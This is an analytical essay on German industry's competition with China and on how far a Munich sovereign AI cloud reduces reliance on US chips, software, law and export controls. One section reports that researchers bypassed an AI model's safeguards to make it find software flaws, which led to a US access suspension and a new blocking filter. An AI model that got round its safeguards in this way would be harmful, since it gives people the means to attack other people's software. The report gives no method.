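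Chinese competition in other countries is a bigger danger to German exports than the loss in China. China buys about 5 percent of German exports, and the €24 billion loss there comes to roughly 1.5 percent of the total. If Chinese competitors took a twentieth of Germany's sales in all other countries, the loss would be three times as large. Rhodium Group finds that China has already overtaken Germany in world exports of machinery and is close to doing so in vehicles and chemicals. Its later report for the US Chamber of Commerce, *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy*, adds that falling Chinese prices hide part of the change. For many products, China's gains in market share are about twice as large by volume as by value.

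### How much AI could win back

AI can lower production costs, so it should help most where Germany loses on cost. European car-parts makers put their cost disadvantage at up to 35 percent. Suppose a part costs €135 to make in Germany and €100 in China, and labour is 30 percent of the German cost. If AI raised labour productivity by 25 percent, the middle of the range for the successful Chinese manufacturers, the labour cost per part would fall by a fifth and the German part would cost €127, which would close less than a quarter of the gap.

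But the 25 percent comes from Chinese factories, which will keep improving too. If the Chinese company made the same improvement, and labour was 20 percent of its cost, its part would cost €96. The German part would still be 32 percent more expensive. AI in production narrows the gap permanently only if German companies gain more from it than Chinese ones do.

The exchange rate has had a larger effect. The yuan has lost nearly 20 percent against the euro since mid-2022. If the Chinese company pays all its costs in yuan, the part that costs €100 today would have cost nearly €125 at the old rate. Imported materials make the real difference smaller, but it is probably still well above the €8 that AI saves in this example.

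AI could do more to shorten product development. A carmaker that launches a model a year earlier has a newer car to sell, whatever its costs. BMW's virtual factory and PhysicsX's simulation models both shorten this work, and so could specialised machines that a Chinese company can't yet copy. China also aims to cut development times in the car industry by 20 percent.

Better factories can't do much about subsidies, a cheap yuan or Chinese customers' preference for Chinese brands, though governments can respond to the first two. Rhodium Group advised Berlin to "seize the controls" by setting long-term priorities for industry and technology and acting on them. DW quoted this advice in its article on industrial AI, but Rhodium was writing about trade and economic policy and did not propose AI as a remedy. Industrial AI is mostly a way to "run faster", which Rhodium warned would not be enough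 on its own. It wanted Merz to back targeted protection for European industry, including a credible threat to restrict access to the European market.

In May the Centre for European Reform (CER), a think tank, found that the EU's response was still too slow and too narrow. Its *China shock 2.0* (2026) warns that car, machinery and chemicals production could concentrate further in China, making it easier for Beijing to pressure Berlin by withholding supplies. China's trade surplus with the EU was still growing by about 30 percent a year, according to CER. Protection has drawbacks, since German manufacturers buy many Chinese parts and Beijing could retaliate, but it can affect prices within months, whereas training a workforce to use AI takes years.

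German companies can succeed with AI even if their German factories gain little. Siemens showed more than 20 new products at the Shanghai industry fair in October, and 13 of them came from its developers in China. Carmakers are also moving research to China, and they increasingly have to reinvest their Chinese profits there. BMW can use the same virtual factory and inspection models at its plants in Shenyang as in Munich. That would make BMW more competitive in China, but cars built in Shenyang would not count as German exports.

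## How far the Munich cloud reduces dependence on the United States

German manufacturers trying to keep up with Chinese ones will do much of their AI computing on American chips, wherever the computers are. Deutsche Telekom nevertheless sells the Munich cloud as a step towards independence. At the presentation in November 2025, it said the centre would make Germany Europe's "leading sovereign AI hotspot". A T-Systems advertisement, medianet's *Souveräne KI für Europa’s Unternehmen* (2026), promises that customers can run AI there without becoming dependent on American hyperscalers, the large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. That promise doesn't cover chipmakers, and customers in Munich still depend on Nvidia, which the same advertisement names as Telekom's partner.

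### Who supplies each layer

| Layer | Main suppliers in Munich | Whose law reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Site and power | Polarise, German electricity grid | Germany and the EU |
| Operator | T-Systems, with Polarise for physical work | Germany and the EU, perhaps the US through Telekom's business there |
| Chips | Nvidia | US export law, even after delivery |
| Networking | Nvidia links inside the B200 servers, fibre-optic lines outside | US export law for Nvidia's parts, German law for the lines |
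| Chip software | Nvidia | US |
| Cloud platform | T-Systems and SAP | Germany and the EU, perhaps the US through their business there |
| Models | open models from several countries, including Soofi | mainly the law where they run, plus the developer's licence |
| Applications | Siemens, SAP, PhysicsX, Perplexity and others | Germany, Britain or the US, depending on the company |

German companies run the data center and the cloud service, but Nvidia supplies nearly all the computing hardware. Even Soofi, part of an effort that a T-Systems announcement described as "entirely in European hands", had around 130 Nvidia servers reserved for it.

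Nvidia's software may make customers more dependent on the company than its chips do. CUDA, the layer through which programs use an Nvidia GPU, is almost two decades old, and developers have written a great deal of engineering software directly for it. A data centre can buy another company's chips in a single order, but its customers then have to adapt their programs and test them again, and the obvious replacement, AMD, is also American.

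A German supplier can also be subject to US law. In May 2025 the US government restricted sales of chip-design software to China. Siemens had to comply because its software business is headquartered in Texas, and Chinese customers lost access until the government lifted the restriction in July. Siemens' simulation software in Munich comes from the same division.

American applications can also run under German management. Four weeks after the Munich opening, Deutsche Telekom announced that T-Systems had become a "Sovereign Partner Cloud" provider for ServiceNow, an American company whose software handles IT requests and other office routines. T-Systems manages licensing, hosting and operations on its own cloud, according to Converge Digest (2026). A German company therefore controls the computers holding the data, but ServiceNow still writes the software and its updates.

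### If an American authority demands data

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires a provider under American jurisdiction to hand over data it possesses or controls, even if the data are in another country. The act settled a dispute about emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Investigators still need a legal order, which is normally a judge's warrant if they want the contents of a customer's files.

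An American court can issue a warrant for designs that a German machine builder stores with Microsoft in Frankfurt. Microsoft can challenge the warrant, but it can't refuse just because the data is in Germany. EU data protection law restricts such transfers of personal data, and the Data Act restricts those of industrial data, so Microsoft might have to violate EU law to comply with the warrant. In June 2025 a Microsoft France executive told French senators under oath that he could not guarantee French data would never go to American authorities without France's consent.

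A German operator helps most with this risk, because T-Systems has no American parent that a court could order to hand over the files, and Nvidia doesn't hold the data that customers process on its chips. The protection is incomplete because Telekom owns most of T-Mobile US and earns more than half its revenue in the United States. An American court could claim jurisdiction over Telekom and argue that it controls the data T-Systems stores in Munich. That case would be harder to make than the one against Microsoft, but Telekom has too much business in the United States to ignore it.

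Customers can reduce the risk further by encrypting stored data and keeping the keys themselves. This doesn't fully protect data in use, because a GPU normally has to work on decrypted data.

### What Washington ordered in June 2026

On 18 June, Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues wrote for Dezernat Zukunft that the US government had barred foreigners from Anthropic's most powerful model. The ban ended 12 days later.

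Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defending computer systems. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans.

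The concern turned out to stem from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find software flaws. Anthropic found that weaker models could find the same flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

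Access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly. A group of American organisations regained it after the government approved this on 26 June. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the order had cut off ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, while the American companies Cisco and Dragos kept an earlier preview version. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, after negotiations between Brussels and Anthropic, according to *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

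This fits the claim by Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues that Washington can delay Europe's access to the best models but not end it. They estimate that the best open models lag by four months on average, and ENISA waited three months for access. But a delay can remove most of a model's value. For an agency that defends networks, a better model matters most during those months.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The law firm warns that such an order also applies to programs that pass requests to the model in the background. A manufacturer could therefore lose a function of its maintenance software without having known that it relied on an American model. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that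 Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

### If a supplier withdraws service

The Munich cloud would not have helped a company using Fable 5 in June, because Anthropic doesn't release the model's parameters, so T-Systems can't run a copy. The order would not have affected a customer running a downloaded model in Munich, but that customer could also have rented an American company's servers, since the order covered the models and not cloud computing. Having a German operator matters only if Washington also restricts cloud services.

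Nvidia too could end support, licences and security updates. The company said in 2025 that its chips have no kill switch, so installed GPUs should keep working for some time. But without security updates, T-Systems would soon struggle to persuade carmakers to keep their designs in the Munich cloud.

After the June order, Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to new models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that officials can test them before release. Future disputes may therefore delay new models more often than they interrupt existing services. Delays would be easier for businesses to manage, because they would not yet have built processes around the model.

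### If an export rule stops new chips

American export rules cover Nvidia's chips wherever they are. The rules can limit who buys the chips, where a buyer may send them and, increasingly, which customers a data centre may serve.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese laboratories had been renting Nvidia chips abroad that they couldn't import. Washington can restrict who uses the chips even when they are in a third country and belong to a company there.

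In Munich, the rule could raise awkward questions about German firms. The robot maker Kuka, for example, has a Chinese owner, and earlier American chip rules depended on where a customer's parent company had its headquarters. Kuka would probably need far too little computing power for the rule to matter, but T-Systems would still have to know who owns its largest customers to comply with an American law.

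Germany can buy Nvidia's chips now, but it can't be sure this will last. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have put Germany among the countries with the freest access and capped sales to Poland, another EU member. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

A German operator can't do anything about a halt in deliveries of new chips. If deliveries ended and 5 percent of Munich's 10,000 GPUs failed each year without being replaced, about 8,600 would be left after three years. If new chips doubled in speed every two years, the centre would by then have about 30 percent of the computing power of a rival with 10,000 new GPUs. It could still run existing models, which would give Germany time to react. The planned expansion is more exposed because it depends on B300s that Nvidia still has to supply.

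### If prices rise

T-Systems competes with the American clouds, which should make it harder for them to raise prices in Germany. But T-Systems has to pass on much of what Nvidia charges. Nvidia's list price for AI Enterprise, one of the software packages in the Munich cloud, has been $4,500 per GPU per year, or about €0.44 an hour. If Nvidia doubled that price, a GPU that rents for €3 an hour would have to cost almost 15 percent more. Discounts would make the actual increase smaller.

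Amazon and Google design their own AI chips and can shift some work to them if Nvidia becomes too expensive. T-Systems has no such alternative yet, so a German operator may be more exposed to Nvidia's prices than an American one.

### Chips from Dresden

Sparxity's chips are the alternative closest to being used in the Munich cloud. Digital Minister Wildberger wants them there to strengthen technological sovereignty, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz*. Sparxity and T-Systems have signed only a letter of intent, not an order.

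The company, a spin-off from TU Dresden, was called SpiNNcloud until October 2026. Its SpiNNaker2 chip is modelled on the brain, where most cells are inactive at any moment, and skips calculations that a task doesn't need. Peddie (2026) reports in *Sparxity sells brain-inspired sparse AI systems* that the chip has 152 small processor cores from the British company Arm.

Sparxity has a working product. It has built more than 70,000 chips in three designs, installed 12 racks and found over 30 customers, according to *Dresden AI chipmaker Sparxity closes Series A, taking funding to $90M* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its new system at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre has 656,640 cores, according to *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich* (Peddie, 2026). That equals 4,320 chips if each has 152 cores.

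It is much less clear that Sparxity's chips can replace Nvidia's. Sparxity says its current systems do some calculations 10 times faster and some machine learning with 18 times less energy, but it chose the tasks. It is developing new chips for running AI models and aims to make them up to 44 times faster when a model is very sparse, meaning that only a small part of it is active at a time. A chip that gained this much speed only by skipping the inactive parts would have to skip about 98 percent of the work. Nvidia's chips can already skip the large blocks that models like Soofi S leave unused, so Sparxity's advantage has to come from skipping smaller parts.

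Customers would also have to move their software from CUDA. If Sparxity succeeds, the most likely first use in Munich is running trained models cheaply, while training stays on Nvidia's chips. Sparxity has raised $90 million since 2021, less than a third of what Telekom is spending on its second stage.

The SpiNNaker2 chip is also partly American. GlobalFoundries, an American company, manufactures it in Dresden and has invested in Sparxity, as has the venture arm of the American arms maker Lockheed Martin. Making the chip in Dresden would still help a lot in a crisis, because Germany wouldn't have to wait for a shipment from Taiwan.

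Researchers at the Technical University of Munich are working on other AI chips, which combine several small chips in one dense package and process data locally. TUM's *Greater Technological Autonomy Through New AI Chips* (2026) presents them as a step towards autonomy, but they are a research design, so a data centre that needs chips next year cannot use them.

### The plan by Bull and Schwarz Digits

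On 3 November 2026 the French supercomputer maker Bull and Schwarz Digits, the Schwarz Group's IT arm, announced a plan for a European AI and cloud system. Bull would build the servers in Angers, in western France, with its own liquid cooling, and Schwarz Digits would provide its cloud, STACKIT. Data and operations would stay under European control. *Bull and Schwarz Digits plan a sovereign European AI and cloud stack* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Schwarz Digits manager who said Europe can deliver such technology "entirely on its own terms".

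That goes too far, because Bull doesn't make AI processors. It built the JUPITER supercomputer around Nvidia's. The plan would move server construction to Europe, whereas Munich relies on Nvidia's own servers, but an American export rule could still block the chips that go inside. The two companies have signed only a memorandum of understanding, but their plan is less speculative than one for a new chip because STACKIT and the Angers factory already exist.

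They also want to design servers together to the standards of the Open Compute Project, which publishes hardware designs for anyone to use. This could make it easier to change suppliers later. Schwarz Digits is also spreading its purchases. Telecompaper's *Fujitsu, Schwarz, Fsas deliver sovereign IT infrastructure in Europe* reports a partnership that combines STACKIT with technology from Japan's Fujitsu. Buying from Japan still leaves the company dependent on a foreign supplier, but one government would find it harder to cut off two suppliers in different countries.

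### Whether partial independence is worth its price

Koerte of Siemens told Forsdick that no region has sovereignty, and even Nvidia relies on factories in Taiwan, memory from South Korea and machines from the Netherlands. But this dependence is unequal. Washington cut off all foreign access to two AI models within hours, and no European government has comparable power over an American manufacturer. Siemens also works closely with Nvidia and sells software from Texas, so it has more to lose than most from a European break with America.

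The ministers' position is closer to Koerte's than Telekom's slogans are. At the November 2025 presentation, Wildberger spoke of a sovereign AI industry but said Germany could develop its own skills only through open exchange and partnerships. The declaration with Nvidia a year later reflects the same view. If sovereignty means having other options when a partner becomes difficult, the Munich cloud provides some of it.

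Those options needn't cost more. In June, T-Systems won a contract to build and run a private cloud for Volkswagen's applications worldwide. The companies expect lower costs and more control, according to WebWire's *Major Contract*, a Telekom press release. The contract covers general business computing, where German providers can compete more easily than in AI.

Where independence does cost extra, a company can treat it as insurance. Suppose that losing its American cloud would cost a company €5 million in lost production. A German provider that would prevent the whole loss charges €200,000 a year more. A backup on the company's own server, with a downloaded model and tested software, costs €50,000 a year and would prevent €3 million of the loss. The backup pays for itself if the chance of a cut-off is above 1.7 percent a year. Choosing the German provider instead makes sense only above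 7.5 percent, because the extra €150,000 prevents only another €2 million of loss. (All the figures are invented.)

A company worried mainly about cut-offs should probably start with the backup. If it is more worried about an American court demanding its designs, the backup would not help, and the German provider may be worth the full premium. Neither offers much protection if the supply of new chips is stopped.

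If thousands of manufacturers used the same American clouds, Washington could gain great leverage in a trade or defence dispute by threatening to cut them off. Each company that can carry on without those clouds weakens the threat a little but gets only a tiny part of the benefit, so the government has more reason than any one company to pay for an alternative. This is a fair argument for public contracts with German operators, provided officials check that the service would keep running if the American suppliers stopped cooperating.
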